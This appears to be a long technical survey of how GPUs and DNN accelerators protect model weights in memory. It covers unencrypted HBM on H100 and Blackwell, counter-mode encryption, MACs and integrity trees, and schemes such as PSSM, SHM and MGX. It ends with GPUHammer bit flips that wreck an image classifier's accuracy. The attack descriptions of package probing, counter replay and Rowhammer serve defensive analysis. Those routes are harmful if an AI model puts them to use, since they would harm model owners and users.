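An H100 decrypts the example company's weights as they arrive over PCIe, then keeps them in HBM as plaintext for as long as the model runs. The GPU's firewall blocks the host from reading that memory. It does nothing about an attacker who bypasses the GPU and reads the memory chips, or the wires leading to them, directly. The designers of Graviton and the H100 accept that risk, and their argument runs roughly as follows:

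1. HBM connects to the processor through very dense wiring inside a sealed package.
2. Anyone who wants to tap that wiring has to open the package and will probably destroy the chip.
3. Encrypting and checking all memory traffic would take up bandwidth and capacity that the accelerator needs.
4. Plaintext in HBM is therefore an acceptable risk.

Encrypting HBM would help mainly against physical attacks. The memory controller would decrypt data for any request that the GPU accepted, so a program that got past the GPU's access controls would usually receive plaintext.

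### Graviton's and NVIDIA's reasons

Volos and colleagues compared HBM with ordinary CPU memory, whose copper traces are easy to tap. They judged it "extremely hard for an attacker to open a GPU package and snoop", even with physical access to the card, and considered it "a reasonable assumption to include on-package memory within the trust boundary". They also wanted to save memory capacity and bandwidth, "already a precious commodity on accelerators". They could leave the memory controller unchanged largely because they trusted HBM.

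NVIDIA leaves the H100's HBM unencrypted because its engineers consider it safe from interposers, devices that an attacker inserts into a connection to record the signals. These are unrelated to the silicon interposer that joins the GPU to its HBM. In the H100 white paper, Nertney lists protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal, meaning that interposers on buses such as PCIe and DDR "cannot leak data or code". Without encryption, the HBM runs at full bandwidth in confidential mode.

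Nertney puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, and Nertney and Mandakolathur kept that exclusion when they extended the paper to Blackwell. Neither version defines "sophisticated" in terms of money, time or equipment. Gu and colleagues give the example of removing the package material to probe the internal wiring or the HBM. They exclude this attack because the dense layers make it difficult and it carries "a high chance of permanently damaging the silicon".

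### What encrypting HBM would cost

AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, so a GPU with 8 TB/s of memory bandwidth would have to process about 500 billion blocks a second to encrypt all its memory traffic. If one hardware unit completed a block every cycle at 2 GHz, the GPU would need about 250 units. They would take up chip area, use power and add a short delay to each read.

CPUs already encrypt their memory, and *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this slows a language model. On a single Intel server processor, Llama 2 ran 3 to 7 per cent slower in a TDX virtual machine than in an ordinary one. The largest delays came in the steps that move the most data, so the paper concluded that memory encryption was a major cause.

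On an H100 in confidential mode, the same team measured a throughput loss of 7.5 per cent, which fell to 4.4 per cent as batches and prompts grew. They attributed the losses to PCIe transfers and launching GPU programs. Encrypting the HBM might add a few per cent more, but the CPU figure is a poor guide because a GPU keeps thousands of threads ready and can often run some of them while others wait for memory.

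Detecting changes to memory takes more space than encrypting it. In the traditional CPU arrangement that Wang and colleagues describe, each 64-byte block needs an 8-byte MAC and an 8-byte counter. The example company's 60 GB of weights would need another 15 GB for these, leaving 5 GB free on an 80 GB card. Designs made for accelerators need much less space. Encryption without integrity checks needs almost no extra memory, so limited capacity is a better reason to omit integrity protection than to leave HBM in plaintext.

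### Who could open the package?

A technician with a bus analyser and an hour alone with the server could tap PCIe but not HBM, so the case for trusting HBM is strong against that attacker. The case is weaker against an operator who owns the building, or a government that can compel the operator, because they can buy spare cards and practise the attack on them.

Chrapek and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000 and the cost of training and fine-tuning a large model at tens of millions of dollars. An attacker who ruined 20 cards would lose about $600,000, little compared with the value of the weights. Every copy of the weights is the same, so the attacker needs to succeed only once. Prompts are less attractive, since a probe would capture only those that one GPU handled while the probe was in place.

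The attack has to leave the GPU working, because DRAM soon loses its contents without power and a careful customer releases the weights only to a GPU that has passed attestation. The attacker would therefore have to open the package, attach the probes, start the GPU, pass attestation and record the signals while the model ran. An opened GPU would presumably still pass, because the attestation report covers firmware and settings but probably not whether the package is intact.

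Recording the signals would also be hard. A Blackwell GPU with eight HBM stacks has 8,192 data connections, and at a total of 8 TB/s, each carries nearly 8 gigabits per second. A probe must pick up that signal without disturbing it. Because a conventional model reads the same weights for every token, an attacker who could probe only a few wires at a time might still collect the weights piece by piece over many runs, though each move of the probe would risk breaking the chip. Corrupting a few bits would require access to far fewer wires than copying the weights.

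Chip makers and failure-analysis companies already have some of the skills needed to probe on-package memory. They routinely open packages and use focused ion beams to cut and expose wires inside finished chips. Doing this to HBM while the GPU runs at full speed is much harder. In their threat models, Volos and colleagues, NVIDIA, and Gu and colleagues all argue from how the package is built. They cite no attempt to probe HBM in a working GPU and don't estimate how long it would take or how often it would succeed. Even if no one has published such an attack, that would be weak evidence that it is impossible, because the laboratories most able to do it may have little reason to publish.

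An attacker might also tamper with the package before it is sealed. Volos and colleagues mention that the assembler could insert a malicious die between the GPU and the memory, but they leave this attack out of scope. Plaintext HBM therefore adds the memory manufacturer and the package assembler to the TCB. Encryption inside the GPU die would largely remove both from the TCB for confidentiality, since a die outside the encryption boundary would receive only ciphertext.

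Some attacks do not require opening the package. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work on electromagnetic side channels in NVIDIA GPUs, and some software can flip bits in DRAM by accessing it in certain patterns. The difficulty of probing HBM does not protect against either attack.

### What remains in memory after a reset

DRAM keeps its contents for a short time after the power goes off, and for longer if it is cold. In a cold-boot attack, an attacker restarts the machine quickly, or chills the memory modules and moves them to another machine, and reads what is left. HBM is harder to attack this way because the attacker cannot unplug it from the GPU, and has to either read it through that GPU or open the package.

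Nertney presents the H100's memory lock as a defence against this attack. After a reset, the lock holds until the firmware has wiped the old data. The lock matters because Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker can remove a GPU from its slot and put it back.

Debugging connections could also give an attacker access without opening the package. NVIDIA disables JTAG, a common hardware debugging port, in confidential mode. It also limits the server's management controller to anonymous information about the card's health.

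Wiping works only if the firmware does it correctly after every reset. If the GPU encrypted its HBM with a key that it discarded at reset, leftover data would be unreadable even if a bug let someone skip the wipe. This is probably the strongest practical reason to encrypt HBM, since firmware bugs are a more common threat than laboratory attacks with an ion beam.

### Phones and laptops with memory in the package

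The argument for HBM does not cover all memory that a manufacturer might call "on-package". In many phones, a separate package of LPDDR memory sits on top of the processor's package, and solder balls connect the two. In Apple's M-series laptops, the LPDDR sits beside the processor on a shared base. Both arrangements shorten the wires and remove exposed circuit-board traces, but neither has HBM's dense connections through silicon.

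The solder balls under a phone's memory are a fraction of a millimetre apart, compared with tens of micrometres for the connections under an HBM stack. A skilled repair technician can lift the memory package off a phone's processor without cutting into either chip. An attacker could in principle fit an adapter between them to record the signals, as with memory on a circuit board. Volos and colleagues based their argument on the silicon interposer, so it does not apply to these devices.

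The package gives no protection against the host either, because the operating system can address this shared memory wherever it sits.

### How 51 designs fare

Wang and colleagues grouped the designs in their survey by the memory each one uses and asked what an attacker could do if the data in that memory were unencrypted. A design can appear in more than one row. They have no separate category for LPDDR inside a processor's package.

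| Memory | Physical threat without encryption | Designs listed |
|---|---|---|
| Stacked memory such as HBM | Minimal | 9, including Graviton and the H100 |
| GDDR or LPDDR on the accelerator's board | Probing and tampering | 14, including HIX and HETEE |
| DDR or LPDDR shared with the CPU | Physical reading and tampering | 13, including sNPU |
| The server's own DDR modules | Physical reading and tampering, including cold-boot attacks | 4, including HETEE and GuardNN |

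Their total of 30 designs with missing encryption also includes designs with an unencrypted PCIe link. Their table names only 28 different designs with such a gap, but two appear twice in the row for shared memory, which would explain the difference. All of the 28 except GuardNN leave the memory the accelerator uses unencrypted. GuardNN encrypts that memory but leaves gaps in the server's memory and on the link.

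The row for memory on the accelerator's board includes the Intel, AMD and Arm designs that use TDISP. These designs protect the CPU's memory and the link, but leave protecting the accelerator's memory to its manufacturer. Their exposure would be minimal with an HBM GPU and serious with a graphics card whose GDDR is unencrypted, so the figure of 30 should not be read as a count of broken products.

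Whether Graviton can trust GPU memory also depends on the device. Volos and colleagues tested it on a GTX 780 and a Titan Black, which both have GDDR5 on the circuit board, so their reason for trusting the memory would not hold on either card. This does not undermine the design, which they intended for server GPUs with HBM, but anyone who implemented Graviton on a card like these would have to add memory encryption.

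The row listing designs with stacked memory also seems incomplete. Wang and colleagues leave out GuardAIn, which keeps decrypted models in high-bandwidth memory.

### Two Blackwell GPUs, two kinds of memory

NVIDIA also appears to encrypt external memory but not on-package memory. Its release notes of August 2025 describe confidential mode on two Blackwell GPUs, the B200 with HBM and the RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition with GDDR7. The descriptions are nearly identical, but NVIDIA adds a sentence for the RTX PRO 6000: "Transactions between the GPU and external video memory DRAM are encrypted." Neither the B200's description nor Hopper's includes this sentence.

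Encrypting GDDR7 memory fits the goal of stopping interposers on exposed buses, because the chips are outside the GPU's package and an attacker could reach their wiring on the circuit board. NVIDIA does not say in the notes whether the GPU also detects altered or replayed data, so we can conclude only that an attacker would have trouble reading the data.

The RTX PRO 6000 also weakens the argument that encryption would take too much chip area and power. NVIDIA evidently has hardware that can encrypt memory traffic on a Blackwell GPU at about 1.6 TB/s. The B200 would need about five times that rate, which more chip area and power could provide. NVIDIA could probably have built this, but seems to have decided that HBM did not need encryption.

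### Does Blackwell encrypt its HBM?

Chrapek and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that the B100, a close relative of the B200, adds encryption of both HBM and NVLink. They gave no source and did not test a B100, which no cloud provider then offered in confidential mode. They made their GPU measurements on an H100.

NVIDIA's documents support the NVLink half of the statement. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe NVLink encryption as part of Blackwell's multi-GPU mode, but they do not describe HBM encryption, even though it would be a notable improvement on Hopper.

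One sentence in their paper could suggest otherwise, because it mentions keys for encrypting and decrypting "the virtual machine and GPU memories" and says that the hypervisor cannot access them. But Nertney used almost the same sentence about the H100 in 2023, and the H100 does not encrypt its HBM. The phrase may refer loosely to data moving in and out of GPU memory.

The performance figures also suggest that the HBM is unencrypted, but they are weaker evidence. In its tests of the B300, NVIDIA says confidential mode can slow inference in two ways, by delaying the submission of work and by reducing the bandwidth between the CPU and GPU. It does not mention memory encryption. Asad and Grunseid likewise found that the B200's arithmetic ran at almost full speed. Plaintext HBM would explain both results, but so would encryption hardware fast enough to cause no noticeable delay.

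None of these documents states outright that the B200's HBM is unencrypted, but the evidence suggests that it is. NVIDIA mentioned memory encryption when a Blackwell GPU had it, and had a strong commercial reason to mention it for its more expensive products if they had it too. Chrapek and colleagues may have assumed that a feature of one Blackwell GPU applied to all of them. A customer who needs encrypted HBM should get written confirmation from NVIDIA and otherwise assume that the B200 does not have it.

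### Rubin

The evidence on Rubin is similar. NVIDIA's technical description of the Vera Rubin platform lists four parts of its rack-wide protection: TDISP, PCIe IDE, encryption of NVLink between GPUs, and encryption of NVLink-C2C, which joins a GPU to its CPU. All four concern links between chips or the admission of devices. The list does not include encryption of HBM4, though NVIDIA calls the result "fully encrypted". VentureBeat describes every bus as encrypted, but that would include the HBM connections only if taken literally.

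NVIDIA says on its product page that the Rubin rack "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states". This does not imply encryption, since a firewall and a wipe at reset also protect memory. On the same page, NVIDIA says that its confidential computing technology, including on Hopper, "encrypts and protects data during execution". The safest reading is that NVIDIA has confirmed encryption of Rubin's external links but has not made clear whether its HBM4 is encrypted.

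Where data is stored may matter more on Rubin than on Hopper, because programs can treat the GPU's HBM4 and the CPU's LPDDR5X as a single pool of memory. NVIDIA suggests moving a model's KV cache, its stored working data about the conversation so far, into the LPDDR5X. That memory comes in replaceable modules, which make repairs easier but which an attacker could remove or tap. Data could therefore move during normal operation from HBM to memory where the argument for leaving HBM in plaintext does not apply. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as a feature of the Vera CPU but does not mention LPDDR5X encryption in its summary of the rack's protections, so customers have reason to ask about both kinds of memory.

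## How is separate DRAM encrypted and checked, and why do GPUs and DNN accelerators do it differently?

Suppose the example company also serves a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters and 16 GB of weights, from a graphics card with GDDR memory. An attacker who can open the server can reach the memory chips. Yuan, Solihin and Zhou (2021) point out in *PSSM* that replacing faulty GDDR chips is common practice, so the skills and tools are easy to find.

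When a GPU's memory chips are untrusted, it can use the encryption, MACs and integrity tree that CPU designers developed for TEEs such as SGX. These protections work on an accelerator too, but they can cut its speed by more than half. Most research since 2020 has aimed to provide the same protection with less memory traffic.

### What encryption, MACs and trees each stop

The memory controller encrypts each block of data before it leaves the chip. The research designs mostly use counter mode:

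ciphertext = plaintext XOR AES(key, address, counter)

The counter is a version number for the block, and the controller increments it at every write. It does the same job as the message counter on the PCIe link. Each AES output is a 16-byte pad, and a 64-byte block needs four of them, so the AES input also includes the position within the block. To read the block, the controller computes the same pads and XORs them with the encrypted data. If the counter is already on the chip, the controller can compute the pads while the data is still on its way from DRAM, so decryption adds very little delay.

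Encryption prevents an attacker who taps the wires or copies the contents of the chips from reading the data, but it does not prevent an attacker from changing it. In counter mode, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an attacker who knew where a weight was stored could reverse its sign without knowing the key.

A MAC detects such changes:

MAC = H(key, ciphertext, address, counter)

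Here H is a keyed hash function. The controller stores the result in DRAM when it writes the block and computes it again when it reads the block. The check fails if the block has been altered. It also fails if the attacker has moved a genuine block to a different address, because the address is part of the calculation.

An attacker can still replay old data by saving a block with its MAC and counter and later restoring all three. The MAC check passes because the three match. An integrity tree prevents this. The controller groups the counters into blocks and hashes each block, then groups and hashes the results until one root hash remains, which it keeps in an on-chip register. An old counter produces a different hash, so the controller finds a mismatch somewhere on the path to the root. Because the MAC already ties the data to its counter, the tree only needs to cover the counters, and this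 smaller tree is called a Bonsai Merkle tree.

Counters in DRAM need this protection even if the designer cares only about secrecy. If an attacker set a counter back to an earlier value, the controller would reuse an old pad at the next write, which would leak information just as a repeated IV does on the PCIe link.

### The storage and the traffic

Storing 16 GB of weights takes 250 million 64-byte blocks. With an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte MAC for each block, the counters take 2 GB and the MACs another 2 GB. A tree with eight hashes per node adds about a seventh of the size of the counters, or 0.29 GB, which brings the total to about 4.3 GB. Using one MAC for every 512 bytes would cut the MACs from 2 GB to 0.25 GB. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) simulated a CPU-style tree in which four levels cover 128 MB and six cover 8 GB, so 16 GB would need a seventh level.

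A 32 GB card has room for all of this, but the GPU also has to read it. At 1.6 TB/s, reading 16 GB of weights takes 10 milliseconds, which limits the model to 100 tokens per second for one user. Reading the extra 4.3 GB for every token raises the time to 12.7 milliseconds and lowers the limit to 79 tokens per second.

Even this assumes that the GPU reads the weights in order and uses every counter and MAC it fetches. Memory usually delivers a whole 64-byte line at once, so a program that reads one block from a random address may also have to fetch a line of counters, a line of MACs and several tree nodes, which at least triples the traffic.

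Yuan and colleagues tested whether the cipher or the extra memory traffic causes the slowdown. They simulated a GPU using a CPU-style design with small caches for the counters, MACs and tree, and it lost about 59 per cent of its speed on average. Making the encryption and MAC calculations instantaneous did not help, because a GPU has plenty of other threads to run while it waits. Making the caches unlimited in size cut the loss to 13 per cent. Faster encryption hardware would therefore do little for such a GPU unless the designer also reduced the traffic.

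Moderately larger caches don't help a DNN accelerator much either. When Hua and colleagues varied the cache size between 1 and 8 KB, the running time changed by less than 1.2 per cent. A neural network streams through far more data than the cache can hold, so the cache replaces a counter before the network needs it again.

### GPUs: finding regular writes at run time

A GPU runs any program it receives, so the hardware cannot predict which addresses the program will write or how often. GPU designs therefore usually keep a counter for every block, and a tree over the counters, for the data that needs them. They reduce memory traffic by detecting data with simpler write patterns.

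*Common Counters* (Na, Lee and colleagues, 2021) recorded the memory writes of programs on real GPUs. Much of the data never changed after the CPU had copied it in, and programs often updated the rest evenly, writing every element of an array the same number of times. In seven larger applications, including two image classifiers, an average of 59.6 per cent of 32 KB chunks had received the same number of writes throughout, compared with 29.3 per cent of 2 MB chunks. Within any one application, the evenly written chunks had at most five different counter values.

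Their scheme keeps up to 15 such counter values on the chip for each program. It divides memory into 128 KB segments and stores a four-bit entry for each, which either points to one of the 15 values or marks the segment as irregular. When the GPU reads from a segment whose entry points to a value, it uses that value instead of fetching and checking the counter in DRAM. A write to a segment invalidates its entry. After each GPU program or copy from the CPU, the hardware scans the counters of the regions that changed and restores the entries of segments whose counters are all equal again.

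The company's weights suit this scheme because the GPU writes them only once, when it loads the model. A single common value would cover all 16 GB, and the map of segments would take 64 KB, compared with 2 GB for individual counters. The scheme still stores the individual counters and the tree, since any segment might become irregular, but it rarely reads them.

Na and colleagues used the simulator GPGPU-Sim to model a TITAN X Pascal, a card with GDDR5X. Common Counters slowed it by 2.9 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for Morphable Counters, an earlier CPU design that packs more counters into each block. For both figures, the team assumed that the MACs sit in a separate chip for error-correcting codes and arrive with the data, so they add no traffic.

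GDDR cards have no such chip. According to NVIDIA documentation cited in *Adaptive Security Support for Heterogeneous Memory on GPUs*, by Yuan, Awad and colleagues, turning on error correction with GDDR takes 6.25 per cent of the memory and about 20 per cent of the bandwidth. The 2.9 per cent is therefore a best case that these cards could not reach without further changes.

PSSM numbers data separately within each of a GPU's memory partitions, so each partition's controller has its own counters and a small integrity tree with its own root. This keeps controllers from fetching duplicate copies of the same counters. The simulated GPU has 32 partitions and sends each successive 256 bytes to a different one. A block of counters from a CPU design covers 16 KB of neighbouring addresses, so all 32 controllers would need it and each would fetch its own copy. Because two partitions can use the same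 local address under PSSM, the partition number goes into the AES input to keep the pads different.

PSSM also makes the counters shorter. Each group of 32 blocks shares a 32-bit major counter, and each block has its own 7-bit minor counter. When a minor counter overflows, the controller increments the major counter and re-encrypts all 32 blocks, but this is rare because GPU programs write to memory much less often than they read. With 128-byte blocks, the counters for the company's weights would take only 125 MB.

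In GPGPU-Sim simulations of an NVIDIA Volta GPU, PSSM reduced the average slowdown across 16 benchmarks from 59.22 to 16.84 per cent. With encryption alone, the slowdown fell from 29.53 to 5.18 per cent, so most of the remaining slowdown came from checking the data.

The 16.84 per cent slowdown depends on shortening each MAC from 8 bytes to 4; with 8-byte MACs it was 19.06 per cent. Yuan and colleagues defend the shorter MACs by arguing that a random change has about a one in four billion chance of passing, that the GPU reboots after a failed check, and that each GPU program runs under a new key. A language model's weights stay in memory while the GPU runs millions of short programs, so the last argument would hold only if the GPU re-encrypted the weights for each program.

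Three of the same researchers later criticized this choice in *Adaptive Security Support*, which proposes a scheme called SHM. They calculate that among the 33 million blocks in 4 GB of memory, two are likely to have the same MAC if MACs are 50 bits or shorter. This probably overstates the danger, because an attacker normally needs a match for one particular block at one address. Still, lengthening the MAC from 4 to 8 bytes seems worthwhile, since it adds only about two percentage points to PSSM's overhead.

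SHM, published in 2022, uses no tree for data that stays the same while a GPU program runs, such as program code, constants and most inputs. This data still needs encryption and MACs, but it has only one version, so an attacker has nothing older to replay. The hardware detects these read-only regions and uses a single shared on-chip counter for all of them. That counter has to change when the CPU loads new data into a read-only region between two GPU programs, because an attacker could otherwise restore the old contents.

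A second detector looks for data that programs read from beginning to end. SHM keeps one MAC per 4 KB page for such data and one per block for data that programs access at random. With one MAC per page, the MACs for 16 GB of weights would take up about 31 MB. A wrong guess by a detector slows the GPU but does not weaken its security. In tests by Yuan and colleagues on 15 memory-intensive programs, SHM reduced the average slowdown from 53.9 to 8.09 per cent. On such programs it performed 9.5 per cent better than PSSM and 84 per cent better than Common Counters.

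Wang and colleagues group Plutus (2023) with PSSM. These designs combine a 32-bit major counter with minor counters of 3 to 8 bits. Very short counters also depend on GPU programs writing to memory infrequently, since a 3-bit counter has only eight values and would overflow constantly if writes were frequent. Plutus reduces counter traffic but doesn't eliminate it, because it keeps the counters in DRAM and protects them with a tree.

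### DNN accelerators: working out the counters from the schedule

ITX uses the IPU's fixed schedule to number the data frames that arrive from the host, and other DNN accelerators can use their own schedules to number memory writes. If the schedule determines how many times the chip has written an array, the chip can calculate the counter instead of storing it in DRAM. Papers on these designs usually call the counter a version number.

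*MGX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a matrix multiplication too large to do in one pass. The accelerator splits the first matrix into two tiles and the second into four, and the result has two tiles. Suppose the inputs have version number 7. In the first pass, the accelerator computes a partial result for each output tile and writes both with version 8. In the second pass, it reads them back using version 8, adds the remaining products and writes the final results with version 9. The program running the multiplication only has to store one version number for each matrix.

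Both output tiles can have version 8 at the same time because their addresses differ, which makes their pads differ too. The program must never reuse a version number for writes to the same address, and it must read each address with the version number from the latest write.

The version number of a layer's output can combine the number of inputs processed so far with the layer's number. The output of layer 12 for the 500th input would have version "500, 12". All the weights share one version number, which changes only when the company loads or trains a new version of the model. Training also produces gradients, the values used to adjust the weights. A two-bit label in each version number distinguishes outputs, weights and gradients. For a network of 127 layers, all the version numbers take up about 1 KB on the chip.

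The tree is no longer necessary because the attacker cannot reach the current version numbers. If an attacker restores an old block and its old MAC, the accelerator checks them with the current version number and the check fails. The MACs remain in DRAM, and MGX uses one 8-byte MAC for every 512 bytes to match the size of the accelerator's transfers. The extra data for the company's 16 GB of weights falls from 4.3 GB to 0.25 GB, or 1.6 per cent of the weights' size.

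Hua and colleagues tested MGX with SCALE-Sim, a simulator for DNN accelerators. CPU-style protection slowed neural networks by 28 per cent on average, and MGX reduced this to 4 per cent. MGX also reduced the slowdown for graph-processing accelerators from 33 to 5 per cent.

Their 2020 version reported less than 1 per cent, but under easier conditions. They simulated CHaiDNN, an open-source accelerator for programmable chips, running small image classifiers, and used one MAC for each 1 KB. CHaiDNN cannot train networks, so they estimated training time from inference and left out the weight-update step. The 4 per cent is a better guide to what a larger accelerator would lose.

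Wang and colleagues describe several related designs. TNPU and GuardNN, like MGX, keep one version number per tile on the chip and store a MAC in DRAM for each block of 64 or 512 bytes. TensorTEE also uses one MAC per tile. With tiles of 1 MB, the MACs for 16 GB of weights would take about 112 KB and could stay on the chip too, but the accelerator has to read a whole tile before it can check any of it. SeDA keeps MACs for whole layers and for the whole model on the chip, and MACs for small blocks in DRAM.

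| Scheme | Where the counters come from | Simulated hardware | Slowdown with earlier protection | Slowdown with the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Counters (2021) | Shared values on chip; the rest in DRAM with a tree | TITAN X Pascal | 11.5% (Morphable Counters) | 2.9%, with no MAC traffic |
| PSSM (2021) | DRAM, with a tree for each partition | Volta GPU | 59.22% | 16.84% |
| SHM (2022) | Shared value for read-only data; the rest in DRAM with a tree | Turing GPU | 53.9% | 8.09% |
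| Plutus (2023) | DRAM, with a tree | Volta GPU | Not listed | Not listed |
| MgX (2020) | Schedule | CHaiDNN | 15% inference, 24% training | Under 1% |
| MGX (2022) | Schedule | Google TPU v1 and Samsung Exynos 990 NPU | 28% | 4% |
| TNPU (2022) | Schedule | Exynos 990 and Arm Ethos-N77 NPUs | Not listed | Not listed |
| GuardNN (2022) | Schedule | TPU v1 | Not listed | Not listed |
| TensorTEE (2024) | Schedule | TPU v3 | Not listed | Not listed |
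| SeDA (2025) | Schedule | TPU v1 and Exynos 990 | Not listed | Not listed |

"Not listed" means Wang and colleagues compare the layout of a scheme's counters and MACs but not its speed. All the slowdowns come from simulations and should not be used to rank the schemes. The GPU papers chose many programs that are limited by memory speed and measured lost instructions per second, whereas MgX measured the increase in running time. A GPU that loses 59 per cent of its instructions per second takes about two and a half times as long to finish, so the gap between the CPU-style designs on the two kinds of chip is wider than it looks from the percentages.

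### What software has to get the version numbers right?

Without the tree, the memory's security depends on the program that supplies the version numbers. In MGX, that program runs from on-chip memory on a small control processor inside the accelerator. The customer compiles it beforehand or inside a CPU TEE, and attestation covers its hash. The version numbers can be public, but only this program may change them.

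Hua and colleagues argue that this adds little to the TCB, because software inside a TEE already handles the secret data and could leak it anyway. That argument covers malicious software, but not the accidental reuse of a version number, which ordinary testing would probably miss. If the program reads an address with the wrong version number, the MAC check fails and the job stops, so the developer notices. But if it writes twice to one address with the same number, every later read still succeeds and the model gives correct answers. An attacker tapping the memory can then compare the two ciphertexts, or restore the earlier data without failing the MAC check. To catch this mistake, a developer would have to check the version numbers directly, for example by recording every write in a simulator and looking for repeats.

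In CPU-style protection, the hardware increments the counter itself, so a faulty program cannot cause this. MGX relies more on the compiler and the accelerator's libraries for security than a GPU with PSSM or SHM would.

The other DNN designs place this trust differently. TNPU runs the NPU's driver in an SGX enclave, which adds the driver to the TCB. GuardNN uses a microcontroller inside the accelerator and does not need a CPU TEE. Vaswani and colleagues object that a hostile CPU could reorder GuardNN's instructions. Their objection also applies here, since correct version numbers do not prove that the accelerator ran the right steps.

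*SoftVN* (2022) offers a compromise for CPUs in which software supplies version numbers for large data structures with simple access patterns, and the processor presumably protects everything else in the usual way. An accelerator could do the same with a small tree for its irregular data, but it would need extra hardware.

### Irregular access and a growing attention cache

A fixed schedule still lets the accelerator read data in any order and any number of times, because reads never change a version number. A mixture-of-experts model could therefore pick different weights for each token. Writes under one version number can also happen in any order, provided that each address receives only one write.

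Hua and colleagues tested this in 2020 with dynamic pruning, in which the network skips values that are zero or close to it. With one method of storing the values, processing one image took between 1.9 and 2.2 million memory accesses. The version numbers still depended only on the layer and the input, because skipping a write does no harm if nothing reads that address later.

The KV cache of a language model is a harder case. It grows by one entry per layer for each token, and the model reads all the earlier entries to produce the next token. The language model in the 2022 traffic measurements was BERT, which reads a whole passage at once and needs no growing cache, so the measurements do not show whether MGX would work well for a chatbot.

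In the simplest case it should. Each new entry goes to a fresh address and stays unchanged for the rest of the conversation, so one version number per conversation would be enough. Real serving software causes several complications:

- **Small entries.** One attention head's key for one token often takes 256 bytes, half of a 512-byte block. When the second key arrives, the block needs a new MAC. If the version number stays the same, the old MAC remains valid too, and an attacker could restore the block as it was before the second key. The accelerator has to collect two keys before writing, use smaller blocks, or encrypt the whole block again under a new number.
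- **Rejected guesses.** In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them. The large model may write cache entries for tokens that it then rejects, and overwrite them with the right ones. Those addresses receive two writes in one conversation and need a higher version number the second time.
- **Shared and reused memory.** Serving software gives the memory of a finished conversation to a new one, and it lets conversations with the same opening instructions share part of the cache. The accelerator then has to know which conversation wrote each page.

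A version number for each page would solve the last problem. A 16 GB cache in 64 KB pages has about 244,000 pages, so a table with 8 bytes for each would take 2 MB of on-chip memory. A datacentre chip could spare that, but a phone's NPU might not be able to. If the table had to move to DRAM, it would need a tree again, though a much smaller one.

The software that decides which conversation to process next normally runs on the CPU, so Hua and colleagues let scheduling software in a CPU TEE send the accelerator the information it needs. For a chatbot, the serving program, like the compiler, would then have to handle version numbers correctly. None of these problems looks unsolvable, but together they make a DNN accelerator's memory behave more like a GPU's.

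### When the CPU and accelerator use different block sizes

A CPU typically protects memory in 64-byte blocks, while the DNN designs use version numbers for tiles of about a megabyte, so data has to be converted when it moves between them. The two sides first exchange information about their counters and MACs over a trusted channel. For each transfer, the CPU then reads and decrypts the data from its own memory, re-encrypts it in an agreed block size and sends it. The accelerator decrypts it and stores it under its own scheme.

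Wang and colleagues estimated the slowdown for language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters, using SCALE-Sim and assuming that each AES or MAC calculation takes 40 cycles. Their text lists nine models, but their chart shows ten. Setting up the exchange added 48 to 73 per cent to the time before the first token. Updating and checking the information while the model wrote its answer added 40 to 45 per cent to decoding time.

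These figures are far above both the 4 per cent for MGX, which covers only the accelerator's own memory, and the losses of 1 to 3 per cent that Asad and Grunseid measured with tuned software on the B200, which probably leaves its memory in plaintext. The simulation assumes that the CPU and accelerator keep exchanging protected data throughout decoding. A server that holds the whole model and its cache in accelerator memory sends only a few tokens between the two, so it should lose much less. The estimate is more relevant to a system that keeps part of the model or cache in CPU memory. Wang and colleagues did not report how much data crossed for each token, and the estimate is less useful without that figure.

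TDISP removes the bounce buffer, but the data still has to change from one block size to the other. Wang and colleagues recommend that designers make the two sides consistent. That is easier for a company that designs both chips than for a cloud provider that combines one company's CPU with another's accelerator.

### What is known about NVIDIA's DRAM encryption

NVIDIA has published much less about its memory protection than these researchers have about theirs. Its release notes do not name the cipher mode that the RTX PRO 6000 uses for its GDDR7 or mention MACs, counters or an integrity tree. The notes list many limitations, but they do not list any loss of memory capacity or bandwidth from protecting the GDDR7.

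That silence is compatible with encryption alone, which needs no stored counters if the cipher uses only the key and the address. It does not rule out integrity checks, because NVIDIA could use large blocks, or keep counters on the chip for data that rarely changes, and consider the small loss not worth mentioning.

The difference matters most for data that changes. An attacker gains little by replaying weights that the GPU wrote only once. Unless the GPU protects page tables in some other way, replaying an old one could be more serious, because it might direct a program to memory that now holds someone else's data.

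A tester could narrow down the possibilities by comparing the card's usable memory and bandwidth with confidential mode on and off. An 8-byte MAC for each 64-byte block would use about 11 per cent of the card's memory, which the tester would probably notice. One MAC per 4 KB page would use only 0.2 per cent and be much harder to detect.

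## What have attacks on memory shown about these assumptions?

A program can alter memory that it has no permission to write, so it matters whether a GPU checks its memory for changes. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. When a program rapidly opens one row many thousands of times, cells in nearby rows lose charge and some of their bits flip, an effect called Rowhammer. Memory makers defend against it by refreshing every row many times a second and by giving extra refreshes to the neighbours of rows that programs open unusually often. Attackers got round this defence on CPU memory years before anyone did so on a separate graphics card.

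### Bit flips in GDDR6

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reported the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. The researchers tested four banks (independently operated sections of memory) on each of three GPUs. They found eight flipped bits on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6, and none on a laptop RTX 3080 with GDDR6 or an A100 with HBM2e.

A single bit flip can destroy a neural network's accuracy. The researchers let an attacker and a victim take turns on the A6000, with the victim running an image classifier. Changing the top bit of a 16-bit weight's five-bit exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536, so 0.5 becomes 32,768. One such flip cut the accuracy of the ResNet-50 model from 80.26 to 0.02 per cent. Two of the four flips they tried could hit this bit, while the other two hit less significant bits and made almost no difference.

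The card's error-correcting code (ECC) was off in these tests. ECC stores extra bits with the data so the memory controller can repair a single flipped bit. NVIDIA wrote in a July 2025 security notice that enabling ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026). That was a reasonable response to an attack that produced only single flips. But ECC uses some of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10 per cent, so some operators leave it off.

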